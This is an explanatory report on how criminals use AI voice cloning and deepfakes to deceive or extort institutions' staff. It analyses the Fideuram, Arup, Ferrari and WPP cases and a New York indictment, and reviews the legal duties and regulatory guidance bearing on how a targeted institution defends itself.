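# Who must defend an institution against AI used by outsiders to deceive or extort its staff

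## How outsiders use AI against an institution's staff, and who is involved

Generative AI can imitate a particular person's voice or face and write fluent messages in almost any style. Criminals use it against companies, schools, hospitals and public bodies. They pose as executives to obtain payments, threaten employees with fabricated sexual images, and deceive recruiters and help desks. The institutions they attack usually did not build or buy the AI, and often never learn which system the criminals used.

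An invented case shows who is involved. Late on a Friday, a clerk in a hospital's finance office takes a call from an outsider who is using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice, down to its slight impatience. The caller says a supplier will release a replacement scanner only if the hospital pays a £180,000 deposit that day, and that the account details are coming by messaging app. The details arrive during the call, and the clerk makes the payment. On Monday, the clerk learns that the chief executive spent Friday afternoon on a train and knows nothing about the scanner.

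The attacker made that call with a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made from recordings of a particular person to imitate them. A developer built or released the speech model, probably without knowing of this attacker. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are published and anyone can run it, the developer has no account to suspend and no log to inspect. The messaging app is a platform, a service that carries an attacker's messages, calls, accounts or images. A phone network connected the call and displayed a number on the clerk's screen. The hospital's bank sent the money, and a second bank received it and allowed it to be transferred out. The hospital is the target institution, and the clerk is an employee who did more or less what the job requires. The chief executive is also a victim, in a way, and could have done very little to prevent the attack.

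Fraud by the hospital's own employees and harm from AI that the hospital runs are different problems. The hospital chose those people and systems and can discipline the employees or switch off the systems, but it has no such control over a stranger who phones its staff.

### How a voice clone is made

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes voice cloning as a process with three parts. A speaker encoder converts a recording of a person into a set of numbers representing their voice. An acoustic model uses those numbers and a typed text to predict the acoustic features the text would have if that person spoke it. A vocoder then turns those features into sound.

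An attacker needs only a short recording to imitate the chief executive's voice because the acoustic model has already learned from other people's recordings how vowels run into consonants and how a sentence rises and falls. Developers trained one system in the survey on more than 100,000 hours of speech. The recording has to supply only what is particular to the chief executive's voice. Older methods lacked this general training, so each new voice needed its own large database. Sun and colleagues say a few seconds of audio is now enough, while *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) puts the requirement at under thirty seconds.

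By either figure, a conference talk, a results call with investors or a head teacher's welcome video provides more than enough audio. Attackers can get these recordings without breaking into anything, and an institution cannot sensibly forbid its leaders to speak in public, so keeping voices secret is not much of a defence.

A related technique, voice conversion, starts from speech instead of text. The attacker talks, and the software keeps the words while replacing the sound of the speaker with that of the target. The clerk would hear no difference in kind. It matters to anyone designing a defence, though, because a person speaking through such software can answer questions and react to hesitation. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reports that live deepfakes of specific people, in sound or video, now need only limited samples. (A deepfake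 is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not.)

Cloned voices have flaws. According to Sun and colleagues, models trained to minimise average error drift towards an average human voice and can lose a speaker's individual habits. Accents may also slip on rare words. These flaws help forensic software more than a clerk, because listeners are unreliable judges of cloned speech. Rescorla concludes that faces and voices, which people use to identify one another remotely, are not secure against cloning.

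### Impersonation, extortion and other deception

The hospital call is impersonation fraud, which means obtaining money or access by posing as someone whose instructions the victim would follow. A caller seeking access rather than money might use a senior doctor's voice to ask the help desk to reset a password. The FBI files most of the payment cases under "business email compromise", which it now defines to include phone numbers and virtual meetings as well as email accounts. In any channel, the fraud depends on a false belief about who is asking, and it fails if someone checks with the real person in time.

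Extortion can work without that false belief. Suppose an attacker takes a teacher's photograph from a school website, makes a sexual image from it and demands money to keep it private. This is sextortion, a term that covers both real and fabricated images. The teacher knows the image is false, but the threat still works because the teacher fears other people seeing it. Checking who sent the demand will not remove that fear. Some schemes combine deception with extortion. For example, the FBI has warned of criminals who alter photographs to serve as "proof of life" in kidnappings that never happened.

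Other deceptions of staff fit neither description. For example, an applicant may use a synthetic voice in an online job interview. The recruiter is not following the applicant's instructions, and nobody is making threats. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes interviews in which the lip movements on camera do not match the voice. These applicants generally appear to want access to private computer networks.

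### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

After the hospital loses its £180,000, somebody will ask who was responsible. People who ask that may want to know any of four things.

They may be asking who is to blame. The attacker is, and others may be too. A clerk who obeyed a familiar voice may deserve no blame, but a finance director who ignored two warnings that one person could release such a sum may deserve a good deal.

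People who ask who should have defended an institution may be asking who had a legal duty to do so. Statutes, contracts and regulators determine that, but legal duty and blame may not match, because a party can behave badly without breaking a rule.

They may want to know who should do the defensive work from now on. The answer depends heavily on cost. Lawyers and economists use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. If a phone network could stop calls like this one for a penny each, that would be a reason to give it the job, even if no law yet required it to and nobody thought it had done wrong.

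Or they may be asking who bears the loss. By default, it falls on the account holder whose money was taken, here the hospital. Insurance or a court can shift it to someone else, and a legislature can require a bank to refund a customer without any finding that the bank was at fault.

Many bad arguments come from confusing these with one another. One example is "The criminal is to blame, so the hospital need do nothing." Another is "The hospital lost the money, so it must have been careless," which may be more tempting after the event.

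Blame and legal duty are especially hard to assign to those who made the AI. Cumming's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary for the law firm Hogan Lovells on the scientific assessment of the same name, highlights the assessment's finding that liability is uncertain because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and many actors share responsibility. Cumming advises companies to assume that remediation may be slow or impossible when they test their means of redress against AI vendors and critical suppliers. The hospital is worse placed than such a company because it has no contract with the speech model's developer.

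### Why AI rules give a target no duties

The European Union has the most elaborate new law on AI, but it does not contain the hospital's obligations.

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to a party's relation to an AI system. *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses a system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six primary categories of actor in the article, including importers, distributors and authorised representatives.

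If the hospital in the telephone call is in the EU, the company behind the speech model is probably a provider under the Act. The attacker may well be a deployer, since fraud for a living is hard to describe as a personal, non-professional activity, but a deployer's duties are unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud. The hospital fits none of the categories because it neither supplied nor used an AI system. The call meets the Act's definition of a deep fake, which includes audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic, but that definition puts no duty on the clerk or the hospital.

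Two other provisions come closer to giving the target a role. Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the Act applies. This most likely means that the Act protects such people, and the definitions assign them no duties. Article 3 defines AI literacy to include awareness of the harm AI can cause, which resembles fraud training, but a definition creates no obligation by itself. The 2026 amendments added definitions for smaller companies but no role for a target.

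Being attacked gives a hospital no duties under the Act, but it may have duties for other reasons. If it uses AI to sort X-rays, it is the deployer of that tool and is responsible for how it is used. It also becomes a deployer if it buys AI software to screen incoming calls for synthetic voices, so a target can acquire duties by defending itself.

The design is sensible because rules modelled on product safety place duties on those who can change a product or decide how to use it, and the hospital could do neither. Its obligations as a target have to come from law that mostly doesn't mention AI, namely directors' duties, data protection, employment law, sector rules and its contracts.

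### How common the attacks are

Nobody has a good count of AI-enabled attacks on institutions. The best evidence comes from two official sources published in April 2026, but both have important gaps.

The British survey is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. It draws on interviews with 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. In the previous twelve months, 12% had identified someone impersonating the organisation or its staff in emails or online. Among large businesses the share was 47%, but only 155 took part, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. Of all businesses, 38% reported phishing, meaning fraudulent emails to staff or fraudulent websites.

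The survey does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The hospital's telephone call also does not clearly fit any of its categories, because the impersonation category covers "emails or online". One large travel business did describe a fraudulent call in an interview. The attackers had spent twelve months researching one person and nearly stole half a million pounds. DSIT and the Home Office treat that as a complex form of phishing, and it is unclear from the account whether the voice was synthetic.

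The share of businesses reporting impersonation fell from 17% to 12% in two years, with significant drops among businesses of every size. This is surprising because respondents to the previous year's survey had found AI-powered impersonation particularly concerning, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. Attackers may be making fewer but better attempts, staff may be missing more of them, or impersonation may really have declined and the worry may have been excessive. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and its interviews ended before 2026.

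The American figures do identify AI to some extent. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, and marked 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, so most of that money has little to do with institutions. The categories closer to an employer's concerns are much smaller.

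| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | Losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047m | 135 | $30.3m |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122m | 1,764 | $2.9m |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | $363m | 691 | $12.6m |

On these numbers, AI featured in about 1% of the money lost to business email compromise, which is almost certainly not the true share. The label means only that a complaint refers to AI, so a complaint from a clerk who never suspected a clone would not get the label. The trade publication PPC Land concludes that the count is far too low, and for impersonation that seems right. For investment fraud the count could be too high, because a complaint about a bogus fund that merely advertised "AI trading" could get the label. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions but gives no figure for those that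 involved fabricated images. Its tables for older complainants show that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the data cannot show a trend.

Larger estimates of losses depend on the assumptions behind them. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated 2025 losses at $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, $80.7 billion for crime involving cryptocurrency, and $148.2 billion for all online crime, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Each estimate is about 7.1 times the matching FBI figure, so the group seems to have applied a single multiplier for unreported crime. This assumes that victims of AI fraud fail to report it as often as other victims do. The summary also describes AI fraud as having "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI applies its AI label to complaints already counted in other categories.

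Totals from companies that sell fraud detection deserve even more suspicion. These firms benefit from reporting large losses, and their data tend to come from their own customers, who are not typical. When they survey victims instead, they multiply an average loss by a number of victims, and the average is the less reliable figure because a few very large losses can dominate it. DSIT and the Home Office stopped publishing average costs this year because the distribution is so skewed, and the sampling error so high, that the average is not a robust measure. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive attack at £0, while one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more.

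Percentages have a similar weakness. Erukude and colleagues repeat the claim that deepfake incidents rose by 1,740% in North America without giving the starting number. Most of the cases they describe involved identity fraud, mainly with ID cards, which is very different from deceiving a finance office by telephone.

A finance director who needs figures for the board would do better with two modest ones. The first, for frequency, is the British finding that nearly half of large businesses noticed an impersonation attempt within a year. The second, for severity, is the largest sum that one employee can transfer without anyone else's approval.

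## What happened in the large impersonation frauds

Real institutions have lost far more to this kind of fraud than the imaginary hospital's £180,000. Enough is public about three cases to trace them from the first message to the search for the money. In February 2026, criminals took about €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people accused of taking $129 million from companies in several countries. In early 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$26 million) through its Hong Kong office.

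None of these accounts comes from a trial. Most public information about the Fideuram case comes from unnamed sources and a court's seizure order. The New York account is an accusation that no jury has heard, and the Arup account comes from the police, the company and the press.

### Fideuram

Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender, and manages about €450 billion. The fraud began on 23 February 2026, according to a Milan court's seizure order cited in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026). That day Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the message concerned a deal abroad that Intesa was anxious not to lose. The deal needed several urgent transfers, which for technical reasons had to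 go through Fideuram's treasury.

The detail about the treasury was clever because it explained why Intesa's chief executive would bring the problem to the chairman of a subsidiary. Molesini could have ended the fraud at this point with a call-back check, which confirms a request by contacting the supposed sender through details already on file. He presumably had a number for Messina, or at least for Messina's office.

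Instead he received a telephone call. The caller seemed to be Paolo Nastasi, who runs the Italian practice of the law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised the voice, but it was a clone, and the real Nastasi knew nothing about the fraud. Molesini then received emails that appeared to come from the law firm and gave the names of foreign companies and the accounts to pay. As far as the reports show, only the lawyer's voice needed AI, since the message from "Messina" was text and people have been forging emails for decades.

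By this point Molesini had heard the same story by WhatsApp, telephone and email. All of it came from the attackers, though the repetition must have felt like confirmation. A call to A&O Shearman's switchboard would have given him his first independent evidence.

The finance director then made the transfers on the chairman's instruction, mostly to China and Hong Kong. The order really did come from Molesini, so phoning him to confirm it would have achieved nothing. To catch the fraud, the finance director had to ask Messina, or Intesa's own treasury, whether the deal existed. There was some reason to ask, because a chairman normally supervises the people who run a bank and does not order payments himself. Many institutions also require dual approval, meaning that two people must each authorise a payment. It is unclear what Fideuram's rules required, but a second approver who relied entirely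 on the first one's word would have added little protection.

Neither il Giornale nor Reuters mentions a demand for secrecy. The attackers may not have needed one, because a banker who hears about an urgent deal from a corporate lawyer is likely to be discreet anyway.

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm, probably within days of the first message, since La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February. Fideuram alerted other banks, and one in China blocked more than €40 million and returned it. Milan prosecutors, working with magistrates in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. A judge ordered its seizure in May, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). The money trail also includes accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, a Canadian money-transfer platform and two Bitcoin wallets, according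 to Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026).

The published totals do not add up. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites sources who put the amount taken at €95 million, with roughly €53 million recovered and some €36 million missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. A day later, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) put the recovered sum at €59 million, which the newspaper may have calculated by subtracting the missing €36 million from the €95 million taken. La Stampa, also a day after the first reports, put Fideuram's loss at €39.5 million.

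La Stampa's figure may be the best of these, because it fits the others if they are loose lower limits. If the Chinese bank returned €42.5 million, which is "more than 40", and the €13 million in Portugal is added, then €39.5 million of the original €95 million is still missing. That agrees with il Giornale's first report of "at least" €36 million. This is a guess, and nobody has published the €42.5 million figure, but a missing sum of between €36 million and €40 million seems about right. "Recovered" may also overstate what happened to the Portuguese money, which a court had frozen but Fideuram may not have got back.

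Molesini resigned on 12 March, giving personal reasons. Reuters' sources said that neither he nor any other Fideuram executive was under investigation, and il Giornale understood that the bank had taken no action against him. Prosecutors have one named suspect, a foreign national, though Sky TG24 notes that the identity may be invented.

Milan prosecutors are also investigating similar frauds against two other banks, which La Stampa names as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. At one, a manager authorised transfers of about €24 million in May, and investigators found part of the money in Barcelona after it had passed through Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. The other, a smaller bank, lost about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Both inquiries involve cloned voices, but as of late September il Giornale reported no connection between the three cases.

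### The New York indictment

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on 5 November 2026 accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of conspiracy, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. Police in Spain and Britain arrested the three between June and September, and the United States has asked for their extradition. All three are presumed innocent, and the account of their conduct in the next few paragraphs is what prosecutors allege.

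According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. A conspirator would pose as a company's chief executive and ask an employee for help with a confidential transaction. On calls, the group used AI to imitate the executive's voice or image. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys*, adds that the targets usually worked in accounts departments, where staff can send money and seldom hear from the chief executive.

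The supposed executive then told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm working on the same deal. The lawyers were impostors too, and one of them eventually gave the instruction to pay. Speaking to them had no value as a check, because the attackers chose whom the employee would speak to, though it may well have felt like checking to a conscientious employee. An employee who instead rang the law firm's published number would probably have found that nobody there knew about the deal.

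Soall mainly played the lawyers, and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" with wording meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. The script is the clearest evidence in any of the cases of why the fraudsters wanted secrecy. A colleague who has not spent an hour on the telephone with the "chief executive" has no reason to want the deal to succeed, so a short conversation with that colleague could expose the fraud and takes little effort. Real mergers do require confidentiality, so the excuse is plausible, but an institution can tell its staff in advance that no deal is too confidential for them to verify a payment.

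Bot Mutiny's blog post *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) gives the most careful account of the money and closely follows the Justice Department's press release. Prosecutors itemised the losses of six victims.

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
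| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These come to about $31.9 million, so roughly three-quarters of the alleged $129 million came from victims about whom prosecutors have released no details. The money went to accounts in nine countries, and the conspirators then converted it into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors quote Hazan as boasting of laundering more than $400 million in three years. If that is even half true, the victims faced a professional money-laundering service.

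The press release omits how any victim discovered the fraud and whether anyone got money back. It also names no AI product. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout and never "artificial intelligence", although news organisations report the technology as AI. Without knowing which tools were used, nobody outside the investigation can judge whether a developer had a chance to intervene.

The second approver, if a company had one, was the last person inside it who could have stopped a payment. After that, stopping it was up to the banks. A bank asked to send several million dollars to an account its customer has never paid before has some reason to ask questions, but an employee who believes in the deal will answer them confidently.

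The method closely resembles the one at Fideuram, and the alleged scheme ended in the month when Fideuram paid, but different groups have probably learned the same routine. Neither ABC News nor Bot Mutiny mentions a link. Reuters converts Fideuram's €95 million to $108 million, while only about $97 million of the alleged total lacks a described victim, so Fideuram could be one of the victims only if prosecutors left out some of the money that it got back.

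### Arup

Arup's case is older and was for a time the standard example of deepfake fraud. A finance employee in Hong Kong received a message in the name of the firm's chief financial officer, who was based in Britain. CNN reported at the time that the message mentioned a secret transaction and that the employee suspected phishing. He was right, and Arup would have lost nothing if he had telephoned the head office then.

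The employee joined a video call instead, and the chief financial officer and other colleagues appeared to be on it. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee put his suspicions aside. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million. About a week passed between the first contact and the start of Arup's own inquiries. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with the head office in Britain, which he could have done on the first day.

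Hong Kong police told reporters that everyone on the video call except the employee was fake, and that the criminals had built the fakes from recordings on YouTube. The criminals had prepared the video in advance, so it involved no dialogue with the employee, the news site HKFP reported in February 2024. In a later statement, Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images but did not describe how they ran the call.

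If the police are right, almost any unexpected question would have exposed the fraud. Prakash passes on similar advice, such as asking the other person to turn their head or pick up a pencil. That advice was reasonable in 2024, but an employee who relied on it against today's live deepfakes could be badly misled. Checking with the head office would work equally well against a recording or a live fake.

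Somebody else could also have questioned any of the fifteen transfers. The reports do not cover Arup's approval rules or whether the firm's bank queried any of the payments, so it would be unfair to conclude that nobody tried.

Police had made no arrest by early February 2024 and were still investigating in May, when Arup confirmed that it was the victim. Neither HKFP nor Prakash reports any recovery of the money. Arup said that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or compromised its internal systems. The second claim is plausible because the fraud did not require breaking into those systems.

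### Two attempts that failed

Ferrari and the advertising group WPP both faced similar attacks in 2024 and paid nothing.

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number about a confidential acquisition, apparently sent by the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive then took a call from someone with a convincing version of Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. Something in the intonation sounded slightly mechanical, so the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

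The Ferrari executive doubted the voice and settled the matter by asking for something that only the real Vigna was likely to know. Arup's employee also had a doubt, but tested it by joining a call that the attackers controlled. The Ferrari executive's question was a good improvisation, but I would not build a policy on it, because it depends on a recent private conversation that most junior staff have never had with their chief executive, and because quizzing the boss takes some nerve.

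The WPP attack, which the Guardian reported in May 2024, was more elaborate. The attackers opened a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting. There they played a voice clone and YouTube footage of another executive, and posed as Read in the chat window. They tried to get the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business so that they could obtain money and personal details. The attack failed, and Read afterwards warned colleagues to be wary of any mention of a secret deal or payment that nobody else knew about. WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, including the executive the attackers had approached, but did not explain what gave the attackers away, so other institutions can learn less from this case than from Ferrari's.

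### Where someone could have stopped each fraud

In all three large frauds, the person who first received the request had the earliest and easiest chance to stop it. A call to a known number would probably have been enough. Messina and Nastasi, like the hospital's chief executive on the train, could not intervene because nobody checked the request with them.

Colleagues had the next chance to stop the fraud, if they could check the story behind the order regardless of who gave it, and banks had a chance after that. Fideuram was itself a bank, so no outside institution stood between its finance director and the transfer, but its controls flagged the pattern of payments without anyone needing to recognise a cloned voice. The alert came too late to prevent the fraud but early enough to save more than half of the money, whereas Arup took about a week to start investigating.

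| | Fideuram, 2026 | New York indictment, 2024–26 (alleged) | Arup, 2024 | Ferrari, 2024 | WPP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | WhatsApp message to the chairman | Approach to an employee, usually in accounts | Message to a finance employee | WhatsApp messages to an executive | WhatsApp account, then a Teams meeting |
| Pretext | Urgent deal abroad | Confidential transaction | Secret transaction | Confidential acquisition | Setting up a new business |
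| Borrowed authority | Parent company's chief executive and a lawyer the chairman knew | Chief executive and outside lawyers | Chief financial officer and colleagues | Chief executive | Chief executive and another executive |
| Demand for secrecy | None reported | Yes, with a script | Yes, according to CNN | Yes | Unclear |
| Payment | About €95m | More than $129m from many companies | HK$200m in 15 transfers | None | None |
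| Discovery | Internal controls, probably within days | Not public | Employee asked the head office, after about a week | Executive asked about a book | Staff vigilance, details not public |
| Recovery | €53m to €59m returned or frozen | Not public | None reported | Nothing to recover | Nothing to recover |
| Earliest chance to stop it | Chairman calls Messina | Employee calls the chief executive on a known number | Employee calls the head office before the video call | Executive took it | Staff took it |
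| Last chance before payment | Finance director asks Intesa about the deal | Second approver or sending bank | Second approver or sending bank | Not needed | Not needed |

These cases are not a representative sample. They became public because the sums were very large, prosecutors brought charges, or somebody talked to a journalist. Fideuram's loss stayed out of the newspapers for seven months, and the bank still declined to comment when Reuters asked. A school that loses £8,000 to an AI imitation of its head teacher is unlikely to appear in the international press. Failed attempts probably become public only when the company is willing to discuss them, so the ones we hear about are more likely to make good stories, like the one about the book.

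According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the defendants in the New York case targeted thousands of companies. The six itemised victims lost an average of $5.3 million. If the others lost similar amounts, a $129 million total means about 24 victims, or little more than 1% of the targets even if "thousands" means only two thousand. The true number of victims could be several times higher, since prosecutors may have chosen the larger losses to itemise. Some of the targets may also have received only a message, which they ignored. Even so, the great majority of the companies apparently did not pay, and nobody has published what their employees did differently.

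## Working out what the institution owes before an attack

Because no single law sets out what a board must do about cloned voices, the board has to work it out. It does best to start by listing everyone who could fairly complain if an attack succeeded. It can then find the law or contract that entitles each of them to complain, and check what precautions that law or contract requires.

Who has a grievance depends on the attack. The hospital's clerk sent £180,000 to a criminal, which harmed whoever funds the hospital but exposed nobody's medical records. If the caller had instead imitated a senior doctor's voice to get a password from the help desk, the hospital would have kept its money, but patients would have had a grievance over their exposed records.

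### Whom the institution owes, and under which law

Directors owe their duties to the company, though its owners lose money if the directors fail. In the UK, section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person doing the same job, and more if the director has special expertise. A finance director must therefore meet a higher standard on payment controls than a surgeon on the same board.

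Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, is far more lenient toward directors. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision, and later cases that follow it, shareholders who sue over poor oversight must in effect prove bad faith. They might show that directors never tried to set up a system for monitoring risks, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. A board that discussed call-back checks and foolishly rejected them would probably not be liable, but it might be if it knew a single clerk could release millions and ignored repeated warnings about this.

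A charity or public hospital has no shareholders, but its trustees or board must still look after its money and usually answer to a regulator for it.

People whose data the institution holds, including patients, pupils and employees, have clearer rights. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in its own version, requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure personal data. Whether measures are appropriate depends partly on their cost and on the risk to the people concerned. The article covers only personal data, so the call about the scanner probably did not breach it, but the password reset very well might have. The United States has no general equivalent. An American hospital follows federal health-privacy rules, and a bank in New York follows its state regulator's rules.

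Customers may have rights under a contract or the law of negligence. Staff are entitled to a reasonably safe workplace, which matters most when an attacker threatens one of them with a fabricated image. The institution should also review its own contracts, because a bank or insurer may have made particular payment checks a condition.

### Negligence, and what an institution should have foreseen

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for a stranger's crime, unless that party had taken on some responsibility for the victim's safety or property. A bank holding a customer's savings is an obvious candidate for this exception. If a company loses only its own money, there is no outsider to bring a negligence claim against it.

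Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin argue in National Law Review's *Corporate Fraud and Institutional Liability in the Age of Deepfakes* (2026) that American courts are now readier to require institutions to protect customers from third-party fraud. They reason that institutions, especially financial ones, handle the transactions, hold the data and are best equipped to verify identities. The evidence for a trend is thin, since the article's only example is a federal trial-court decision from 2023. The article also repeats a figure that 92% of companies have lost money to a deepfake, which is hard to believe when only 12% of British businesses noticed any impersonation in a year. Such a shift is plausible for banks and payment companies but speculative for a school.

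A claimant must also show that the harm was foreseeable. It is enough that harm of that general kind was foreseeable, even if the details of the attack were not. By late 2026, an institution would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen deception using AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists high-quality phishing content and deepfakes among the things AI now makes possible. The underlying fraud is also much older than the technology. A hospital that knew criminals forge emails from chief executives can hardly call a forged voice unforeseeable if phoning the real executive would have exposed either.

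The precautions that count as reasonable have changed. Ten years ago, a clerk who heard the chief executive confirm a suspicious email by telephone had been fairly careful, whoever had placed the call. Now that AI can imitate a familiar voice, an institution whose written procedure still accepts one on an incoming call is relying on a check that no longer works.

### The nine companies the SEC investigated

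In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, investigated whether nine corporate victims of email fraud had themselves broken the law. The companies had paid criminals who posed as executives or suppliers.

Each of the public companies in the SEC's report had lost at least $1 million, and two had lost more than $30 million, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Report on Cyber Fraud Against Public Companies, Internal Control Requirements*. Together they lost nearly $100 million and recovered almost none of it. Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues, in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, put the largest loss at over $45 million. Morrison (2018), in *SEC to Companies*, calls the methods "fairly rudimentary".

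The law at issue was section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018) explains that it requires a company to maintain accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that transactions have management's authorisation and that nobody gets access to the company's assets without it. A criminal who poses as the chief executive defeats both safeguards, since management has authorised neither the transaction nor the access.

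The SEC brought no charges against the companies or their staff. It cited the circumstances of each fraud and how the companies responded, which in all nine cases included better training. In the passage that Morrison quotes, the commission said that not every victim of such a scam is in violation. It added that companies must "calibrate their internal accounting controls to the current risk environment". Stephanie Avakian, then co-director of enforcement, warned that later victims should not expect the same leniency, according to Thomson Reuters' *Public Companies Told to Reassess Internal Controls for Protection Against Cyber Threats*.

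The statute binds listed companies, and the 2018 report explains how the SEC interprets it without adding new requirements. The report predates convincing voice clones, but its reasoning still applies, because a control that suited the risks of 2018 may not suit those of 2026. In 2024, however, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds and held that the provision covers financial controls, not cybersecurity in general. Rules about who may release a payment still seem to be well within its scope.

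The SEC would have a harder case against a company defrauded as Fideuram was. Fideuram's chairman ordered the transfers himself, after being deceived. Under American law, a company in that position could argue that management had authorised every payment. The SEC might answer that a system in which one deceived person can send €95 million does not give the reasonable assurance the statute requires, but the statute's wording fits this case less neatly than the clerk's.

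### Rules and guidance that name AI-enabled attacks

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) has gone further than most regulators in telling institutions what to do about criminals' use of AI. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, binds the banks, insurers and other financial firms that the department supervises. The department introduced the regulation in 2017, and the last provisions took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Bleakley Platt's *New York DFS Issues Alert on Heightened Cybersecurity Threat Environment*.

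In October 2024 the department sent those firms a letter about AI. Kramer Levin's *NY Department of Financial Services Releases AI Cybersecurity Guidance* quotes its description of AI-enabled social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than machines, as "one of the most significant threats to the financial services sector". Byte Back's *NYDFS Issues Guidance to Mitigate AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2024) summarises the advice, which includes considering authentication methods that can resist deepfakes and training all personnel, explicitly including senior executives, with simulated attacks. Including executives is sensible, since the first person deceived at Fideuram was the chairman.

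The letter adds no requirements to Part 500, as Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. But Part 500 already requires a firm to update its risk assessment every year, and whenever a change in business or technology materially alters its risks. In the letter, the department indicated that it regards AI as such a change, according to Cooley's *Part 3*. A bank that left cloned voices out of its assessment could therefore well be in breach of the regulation. Cooley concludes that firms need not buy controls specific to AI, so long as their assessments, training and access rules take account of such attacks.

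In February 2026 the department added to its advice with a warning about callers who pose as IT or help-desk workers to talk employees into giving up their login details. It recommended procedures for verifying a caller's identity, extra training for staff in frequently targeted roles, and limits on what any one employee's account can reach. This advice fits the hospital's help-desk problem better than its payment problem.

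Two more letters followed on 21 May 2026. One of them refers firms back to the 2024 letter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats*. The letter on "frontier AI models" is mainly about software that finds flaws in computer systems, so a finance office worried about false instructions will learn little from it. The companion letter is more useful to such an office because it recommends login methods that resist phishing, strong identity checks before anyone changes how an employee logs in, and alerts to all staff about current deceptions, according to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters on Responding to a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat* (2026).

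Neither May letter creates legal requirements, though Mayer Brown expects both to inform supervision and enforcement. The department acknowledged that the companion letter exceeds Part 500's minimum "in some instances" but did not identify them, so a compliance officer has to check each recommendation to find out whether it is compulsory.

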